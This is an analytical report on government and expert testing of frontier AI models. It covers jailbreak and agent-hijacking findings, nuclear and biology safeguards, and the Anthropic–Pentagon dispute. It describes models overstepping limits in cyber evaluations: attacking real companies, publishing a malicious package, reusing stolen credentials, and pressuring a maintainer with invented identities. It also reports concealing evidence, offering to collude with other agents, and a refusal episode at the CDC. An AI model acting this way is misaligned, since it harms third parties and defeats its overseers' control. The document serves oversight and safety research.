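Britain's change was milder. In February 2025 the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but the institute kept testing for dangerous capabilities much as before. Its agreements with developers are also voluntary and cover models before release. The main difference is that Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so UK AISI mostly tests products from companies the British government has little power over.

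### Weaknesses that testers found in 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of what the two institutes had found in their products. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* deals with the classifiers that guard Claude against requests for help with the most dangerous weapons. Anthropic let the testers see the classifiers' scores, which rate how harmful a conversation looks. With these scores, a tester whose attack is blocked can still tell whether a change of wording brought it closer to success.

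The testers found that a harmful request could get past an early classifier if it included a false note claiming that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic fixed this flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a way of disguising harmful exchanges that works for many different requests. Anthropic redesigned the safeguard in response, because blocking that one disguise would have left similar ones available.

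OpenAI's account concerned ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and carries out tasks for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the product was built and attacked it after release. It found two previously unknown security flaws and combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and would have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI separately sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways to get around its safeguards against biological misuse.

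Both accounts come from companies describing problems they had already solved, so they are probably more flattering than the rest of the record. Still, the fixes were real, and CAISI found flaws that OpenAI's engineers had missed. Developers have every reason to welcome this kind of finding, because a flaw in a safeguard is embarrassing and often easy to fix. Neither account shows how a developer would respond to a finding that it should not sell the model at all.

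### Tests that reached real systems

Cyber tests carry their own risk because testers ask a model to break into something, often after removing its safeguards. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems.

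All three happened in or around a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that provides cyber evaluations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic stated in its instructions that there was no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, internet access was available.

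Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the victims by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything.

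In a separate incident on 28 July, UK AISI's security team saw data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that seven models attempted 122 times in total. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, then invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

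UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. It admits that it had accepted this risk with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved. Errors in some of its instructions also led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that the exercise had no legitimate solution. These errors don't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent went out of bounds even when it had what it needed.

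Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) confirms UK AISI's case alongside the other three and attributes them to both poor security and the models' conduct. In July, Anthropic had put less blame on the models, describing the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that the targets were simulated.

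In September Anthropic (2026) withdrew that explanation after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it kept attacking in most reruns. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The company also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

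Anthropic found no attempt in these four cases to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents. The British incident, which Anthropic left for a later assessment, involved both. UK AISI reported that one agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless when someone challenged it in public, and that another left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise. Anthropic's September assessment alone therefore gives too mild a picture of what Mythos 5 did that summer. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents over an initial eight weeks, and UK AISI also plans to have METR review the British incident.

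After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models, then resumed them once it had set conditions. Testers must by default cut the test environment off from the internet, check that each exercise can be solved, state what is out of bounds and monitor every run live. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of bounds. In October, US agencies issued ten voluntary practices, including confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work.

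These rules are sensible, and UK AISI adopted similar ones voluntarily. But they give the developer more influence over how outsiders test its models, and a test without internet access may underestimate the danger, since attackers can use the internet. Independence would be better protected if the institutes and several developers wrote the conditions together, so that no company could tighten them for a tester it found difficult.

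### Britain's missing model

On 1 September, four weeks after UK AISI reported its incident, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from UK AISI before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access. According to UK AISI's letter, quoted in ANI's *Build machines that serve us*, Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

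That account does not fully explain Anthropic's decision. Ticong (2026) points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, yet UK AISI was able to test it. Anthropic's pause in outside cyber tests may have contributed, but it would not explain why American testers were given access. There is no evidence linking the decision to UK AISI's unflattering report, and the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release that same month.

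A political explanation is more likely. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. It is not known whether officials had made a similar request about Mythos 5.1. British ministers lobbied against the policy, and on 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that early access would continue. He was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

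UK AISI regained access because two governments reached an understanding, and either government could withdraw from it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the institute was among the outside bodies that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects more refusals. He argues that the US government increasingly treats the country's lead in AI as a security asset, and he calls any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, would make independent testing mandatory. That would be stronger than a voluntary agreement, but a British law could only set conditions for selling a model in Britain. It could not make an American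 company hand over a model that the company did not intend to sell there or that the US government would not let it export. In June 2026 the US government temporarily cut off all foreign users' access to Mythos 5 and a related, more widely available model, Fable 5.

### How the two institutes do on the five tests

Taxpayers fund both institutes, which supports their independence from developers. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company that wanted weak scrutiny would be unlikely to do that, although large developers may also prefer one well-funded federal tester to many state regulators.

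Both institutes get better access than most private evaluators. They can test models with safeguards switched off, and Anthropic has given them unreleased versions of its models and internal security information. The weakness is that the developer grants access separately for each model.

A developer can't pick a friendlier government, but it can decide which government sees a model, as Britain found. Governments also choose what to test, and their interests may differ from the public's. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified assessment of models' cyber abilities to decide which models developers should offer the government before release. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, helps set the standard and makes the final decision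 on whether a model meets it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, check the standard. That would help catch technical errors, but a standard for cyberattacks would still leave out biological weapons and most of the loss-of-control problem.

The American centre is also becoming less independent of politicians. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials will move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Critics told AP that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president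 could bring the centre more influence and money. Both may be right, but an institute cannot easily publish results that embarrass the White House when its leaders answer to officials there.

The two institutes differ most on publication. UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview, and it disclosed its July incident within about a week, including its own mistakes. The American centre has stopped publishing its reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House has not released the testing framework it finalised that month either, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some secrecy is justified, but UK AISI publishes general findings about the same dangers, so security alone doesn't explain why the US withholds its reports and framework.

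Testers' findings have led to repairs, but neither institute's agreements specify a result that would stop a release, and a developer could ignore a finding without breaking any promise. Governments are unlikely to get a veto through a voluntary agreement, so it is more realistic to ask each institute to keep a public list of the models that developers have offered it. The list could include the dates of access, whether the safeguards were off, and whether the developer fixed the faults that testers reported. None of this information would help an attacker. Such a list would have shown on 1 September that UK AISI had not seen Mythos 5.1, which the British public instead learned from a newspaper.

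## Building safeguards with nuclear and biological experts

CAISI and UK AISI mostly look for faults and leave developers to fix them. In nuclear and biological work, some outside experts have also helped design the safeguards, or the tests used to decide when a model needs them. The best-documented case is a classifier that detects conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic built with the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency.

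### How Anthropic and the NNSA built a classifier

In April 2024 the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it for work on nuclear weapons. Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon's cloud business to make the model available in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed nobody had run a frontier model in such a setting before. The pilot lasted until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the subject was too sensitive.

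After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA started work on a safeguard. Anthropic explains that the NNSA used what it had learned to list risk indicators, which are signs that separate a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that they then generated more than 300 test prompts, some concerning and some harmless. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the cycle.

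Each side had information it could not show the other. The NNSA had to keep weapons information classified, so it wrote a list of indicators at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's team, and the engineers could build the classifier without learning the secrets behind the list. Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so it tested the classifier on invented ones based on examples from the NNSA, and the agency could judge the classifier without reading anything a customer had typed. The drawback is that Anthropic can't tell whether the list is complete, and the NNSA's checks covered only invented conversations.

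The classifier was running on a limited amount of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It caught deliberately dangerous prompts sent by Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know about the classifier. It also wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East, where nuclear weapons were in the news. Anthropic found that a further automated step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The company offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

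### What 96% accuracy can hide

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic reported that 96.2% of its labels were right overall. The only errors were missed weapons prompts, which made up 3.8% of all the prompts. Since the classifier missed 5.2% of the weapons prompts, they must have been about 73% of the total. In a set of 300, that is around 220 weapons prompts and 80 harmless ones.

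Very few real conversations with AI models are concerning. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of one million conversations are concerning, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It would catch about 10 concerning conversations and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so only about 1% of flagged conversations would be concerning. Accuracy is a misleading measure here, because this classifier would be 99.9% accurate, while one that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

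The false alarm rate therefore matters far more than the accuracy figure. The table keeps the same million conversations and the same 95% detection.

| False alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | about 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 1% |
| 1% | 10,000 | about 0.1% |
| 3.7% | 37,000 | about 0.03% |

Anthropic's test could not distinguish between these rows. Even with a false alarm rate of 3.7%, a classifier would have about a one in 20 chance of raising no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms. The rate in real use is probably well below 3.7%, because most people ask Claude about things unrelated to nuclear physics. But the rate also depends on the news, as the Middle East conversations showed, and Anthropic has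 not published a false alarm rate for real traffic.

The test provides better evidence on detection. Based on about 220 concerning prompts, the true detection rate for prompts of that kind is probably between 91% and 97%. However, real users seeking help with a weapon may disguise their requests, and Anthropic does not specify whether the final scores came from new prompts or ones it had already used to adjust the classifier.

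Whether 1,000 false flags are a problem depends on what the developer does with them. If the classifier blocks the conversations, 1,000 people lose access to help with their coursework or jobs. If it only sends them for review, a person spending two minutes on each would need about 33 hours. A second filter, like Anthropic's summaries, can greatly reduce this work. If it clears 99% of the false flags and mistakenly clears 10% of the real ones, about 10 false flags and eight or nine real cases remain, which is a manageable number. Because the second filter misses about one more real case, a developer should publish the combined detection rate of both filters.

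### Objections to the nuclear work

Gault (2025) reported several objections to the project in *Anthropic Has a Plan*, an article for WIRED. Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry. The institute notes that she called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Anthropic replies that it is preparing for future risks, since more capable models may give users dangerous knowledge that present ones cannot.

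Khlaaf may be right about the training data, but the classifier would still have a purpose. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, describes how a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government then classified his work. A model trained on public documents might conceivably produce such a design too. The NNSA presumably tested how close Claude came to this, but the public has not seen the results.

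Other critics argue that a chatbot adds very little to nuclear proliferation. The basic science is about 80 years old, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 without AI. Phillips never built his design. The harder task is obtaining enough enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments control and a chatbot cannot supply. Anthropic answers that nuclear conversations are rare but the stakes are very high. That is a fair reason to run a classifier that takes little compute, but it doesn't show that chatbots have made nuclear weapons much easier to build. The critics are probably right that the nuclear risk from today's models is small compared with the biological risk.

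Khlaaf also questioned whether private companies with little regulation should have access to sensitive nuclear data. Anthropic has a good reply in the case of the classifier, because the NNSA shared only the list of indicators and kept its classified information. The concern applies more strongly to the wider relationship, in which Anthropic has offered Energy Department researchers Claude and a team of engineers, who could build tools that connect the model to scientific instruments. The limits on what the NNSA shared for the classifier don't cover what a company might learn through that work.

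Her remaining objection is that nuclear engineering demands precision and language models make elementary mistakes. Such mistakes make a chatbot a poor assistant for a bomb-maker, which weakens the case for the classifier, but they also make it dangerous in legitimate nuclear work. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises plans to use generative AI to speed up the licensing of nuclear plants. Anthropic holds that people should not use Claude for weapons work at all, and a classifier can flag such a conversation whether or not the answers are correct. That is a sensible reply about weapons, but it does not address the risk of errors in civilian work.

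The word "safeguards" adds to the confusion. In the nuclear field, it means measures to detect misuse of nuclear material or technology early and so deter the spread of weapons. A classifier that reads chats does not track nuclear material, so readers who know the older meaning may think that Anthropic and the NNSA have achieved more than they have.

### Testing what a model knows about biology

Biology has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Biological threats involve naturally abundant materials and commonly available equipment, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Lack of skill is therefore one of the main things that stop a novice. Developers need to know how much of the missing skill a chatbot can supply, an effect researchers call uplift.

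SecureBio builds many of the tests that developers use. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that its AI team tripled in 2025 and focused on measuring whether a model expands harmful capabilities, which is harder than measuring whether it knows biology. SecureBio developed one of its best-known tests, the Virology Capabilities Test, with the Center for AI Safety. The test covers practical problems in virology and includes images.

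Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 0.58 on the virology test, against an average of 0.221 for human experts. On two longer tasks, which SecureBio developed with Deloitte and Signature Science, it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Another SecureBio test measures whether a model can get round gene-synthesis companies' checks on orders. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for only one of ten targets, but Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work.

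These scores show how quickly a test can stop being useful, because once a model scores more than twice as high as the experts, the developer can learn little from an even higher score about whether the risk has grown. Anthropic therefore also asked experts to rate the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and another gave it 0. Anthropic also found that people who knew how to challenge the model usually caught its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

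Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 might meaningfully help someone with a basic technical education make a known weapon, and it applies safeguards on that assumption. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. In 2025 it took a similar precaution, activating stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out such help to people with basic scientific training. Anthropic interpreted the results itself in both cases. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that METR's testing supported Anthropic's assessment of how far the model could automate AI research, but it includes no outside body's overall judgement on biological risk.

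### Putting novices to the test

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory that also does biology, worked with OpenAI to test uplift in a real laboratory. In 2024 it planned to study how well experts performed with GPT-4o, which could see and speak. OpenAI hoped that users could point a camera at their equipment and ask for help. In preparatory work with a version that handled video and speech, volunteers found it distracting, and the model often told them to press red buttons that did not exist. The team switched to OpenAI's o1 model and tested people with no laboratory experience.

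Romero-Severson and colleagues randomly divided ten Los Alamos employees into two groups. Both groups had internet access, and one also had o1. Over about three days, they had to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four. The team did not claim statistical significance, and it helped people who got stuck, which may have narrowed the gap. The paper's results after a second attempt are inconsistent, because it reports one more success in the group without o1, which makes two, but gives the total as three.

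Los Alamos National Laboratory's July newsletter item, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), stated that the findings show ways AI can raise novices' skills. In December, the scientists wrote only that their results were consistent with such an effect. A partnership's publicity often appears before its evidence, so it is better to wait for the paper.

Two larger studies came out in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, in which 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology problems on computers. Ten people without scientific training alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked under just one of these conditions. Participants had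 up to 13 hours for some tasks.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with AI, a little more than threefold. They describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On three of the four tests with results from experts, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often scored higher alone than novices using them did, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. AI gave no advantage on one virology task. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect that a model would normally help with finding it.

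Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming the models' safeguards. This does not justify their conclusion that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse, because the figure comes mostly from participants' written answers, and some may have met refusals without mentioning them. Some participants had also worked in testing models and knew how to phrase requests. But even if the true figure is considerably lower, it is a poor result for safeguards that developers presented as protection against this kind of use.

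The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five laboratory tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no scientific instructions. Half had only the internet, while the rest also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. The people judging success did not know who had used AI.

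Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. These figures represent four and five people, too few to rule out that AI doubled or halved the success rate. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

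The two studies are compatible. Models answer biology questions very well, which helps novices with work on a computer, but growing cells also takes hands-on practice. Active Site ran the laboratory trial, and its paper *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that many experts had expected a larger effect. A developer that relied on question-and-answer tests alone would probably overestimate the danger from a novice. It might still underestimate the danger from someone with laboratory skills who needs advice, because neither study tested such people.

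The laboratory trial's bigger weakness is that it was slow. It used models from mid-2025 but appeared in February 2026, and developers have since released much better ones. It also took eight weeks, and evaluators usually get only a few weeks before a release. Computer-based tests can inform release decisions, but laboratory trials are needed to check what those tests mean. The best arrangement would be a permanent laboratory that repeats the same trial with each generation of models. Active Site calls for something similar and would be an obvious candidate to run it.

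### When safeguards are switched off

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where people rate Claude's answers to help train it. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated roughly 133 million exchanges. A biologist testing the model, or a red team attacking the public product, would have had no reason to notice. A partner that helps build a safeguard should therefore also ask for a list of every route to the model, showing which ones the safeguard covers.

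In September 2026, CBS News reported that Anthropic had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. This account comes from Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell how many of those scientists meant harm or how many similar cases the company missed.

### Judging a partner that works in secret

The NNSA's selection and funding support its independence, since a developer cannot choose a more lenient nuclear weapons agency and taxpayers fund the NNSA's staff. The NNSA also had more than a year with Anthropic's models, far longer than most evaluators get. But it contributed to both the classifier and the test. If its list omitted an important indicator, the classifier would probably miss the corresponding conversations, and a test based on the NNSA's own examples would probably miss them too.

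Outsiders cannot check the NNSA's judgement because it is classified. Any reader of the Los Alamos paper can count the participants and notice that the totals disagree, but for the nuclear classifier readers have only three percentages and assurances from two partners who both want the project to look successful. Secrecy is justified here, but it means the public has to trust the NNSA's competence as well as its honesty.

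Scientists with security clearance at another national laboratory, who had not seen the list, could reduce the problem by writing their own concerning prompts and publishing only how many the classifier caught. Harmless prompts would not need clearance, so university departments could supply thousands of questions from nuclear engineering courses and hospital physics, enough to measure the false alarm rate properly. Neither step would reveal anything about weapons.

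The biological partnerships publish more, but developers have more control over them. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that companies often define the scope of testing themselves, and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. It proposes that the US government require independent biological tests of any model it buys, and that developers who submit to testing and fix the problems get some protection from lawsuits. The purchasing rule is a good idea because the government can impose it on its own suppliers. Legal protection is riskier, since a developer could earn it by passing an undemanding test. SecureBio builds such tests, so it would gain work from the proposal.

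Funding is a smaller threat to the independence of these studies than it first appears. Los Alamos paid for its study from its own research budget, while OpenAI supplied the models. But OpenAI has installed its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists across the nuclear weapons laboratories, so the laboratory now depends on a product whose risks it has helped to assess. The funders of Hong and colleagues' trial include the Frontier Model Forum, whose members would welcome a finding that models help novices very little. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, which made it harder to choose a convenient one later, and they published the evidence that pointed the other way.

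None of these partners can make a developer keep a safeguard. Anthropic chose to run the nuclear classifier and could switch it off, and other companies can ignore its offer to share the method. The government can also end the cooperation for unrelated reasons. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over military uses of Claude. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company as a result. If the NNSA stopped updating its indicators, the classifier would keep using an increasingly outdated list, and users would have no way of knowing.

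## When the government partner is also customer and regulator

A dispute over the terms on which the Pentagon could use Claude endangered the NNSA's work with Anthropic. After President Trump's order in February 2026, the NNSA told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent Anthropic stop-work orders, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Until then, the American government had been helping Anthropic find dangers in Claude while buying it for the military. In June the government also restricted who could use Anthropic's newest models.

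A government's roles as safety partner, customer and regulator can interfere with one another, which puts the independence of both sides in doubt. Officials who want a model for the armed forces have a reason not to look hard for its faults, and officials who can block a release can use that power to get better terms as a buyer. A developer may keep quiet about a customer's conduct to protect a contract, or drop a safety limit that the customer dislikes.

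### What the Pentagon bought

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, though the companies may have received much less. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years and covered AI across the whole department.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic gave these users looser rules than its ordinary customers. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. Anthropic could not technically enforce these two prohibitions, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or switch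 off a model after delivering it. It relied on the Pentagon to keep to the contract.

The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host Claude tested each new version before approving it, without supervision from Anthropic. A military customer has more power than most evaluators because it can refuse a model that fails. But it tests whether a model suits its own work, not whether the model is safe to sell to the public, and it does not publish the results.

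### How the talks broke down

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. In emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was too unreliable for weapons that kill without human control, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

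On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. In February his spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The dispute was therefore more about who should decide how the Pentagon uses Claude than about the uses themselves.

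Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implied that Claude was a danger to the military, while forcing Anthropic to supply it implied that it was indispensable.

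Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those, like the Pentagon, that already depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

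Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified systems, and it accepted the clause on lawful use. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. He said the department already recognised these principles in law and policy, and that OpenAI would add its own technical safeguards. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the reported safety layer "safety theater". His judgement needs discounting because he was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer. Still, a limit that rests on law and policy protects a developer less than an outright ban, because the department writes its own policy and its own lawyers advise on what is lawful.

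Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, whose memorandum had justified it, emailed Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and on 9 March the company challenged them in two courts, which reached opposite results.

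| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the Pentagon can do | Exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems | Exclude a supplier from its supply chain, including subcontracts |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Must there be hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

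In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it. The government's entire reasoning was in a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had made their announcements. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The government later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining objection was a lack of trust, which officials tied to the company's conduct in the press. Lin also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

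The judges in Washington had already refused to suspend the other designation in April, during the war with Iran. They weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In its final ruling, the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the statute in the government's favour because national security was at stake, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). As evidence, it relied on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic's objection that an operation the Pentagon was considering would breach its terms.

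The San Francisco record makes that evidence look weaker. The refusals affected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to solve the problem. The complaint about an operation appears to concern one Anthropic executive's comment to a software supplier. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude.

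The department did have one good reason to want another supplier. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders, in a December 2025 meeting, had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either ban. No commander wants to make that call during an attack. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. This is a reason to buy from someone else, but it doesn't justify telling a defence contractor's payroll department that it can't use Claude.

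Neither ruling settles whether Claude is safe, but the one in Washington could affect safety at other companies. Under it, a developer's limit on use can count towards a finding of security risk even if the developer means no harm. Seventeen former national security officials warned the court in October that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the officials had served under both parties, although the best-known signatories worked for Democratic presidents.

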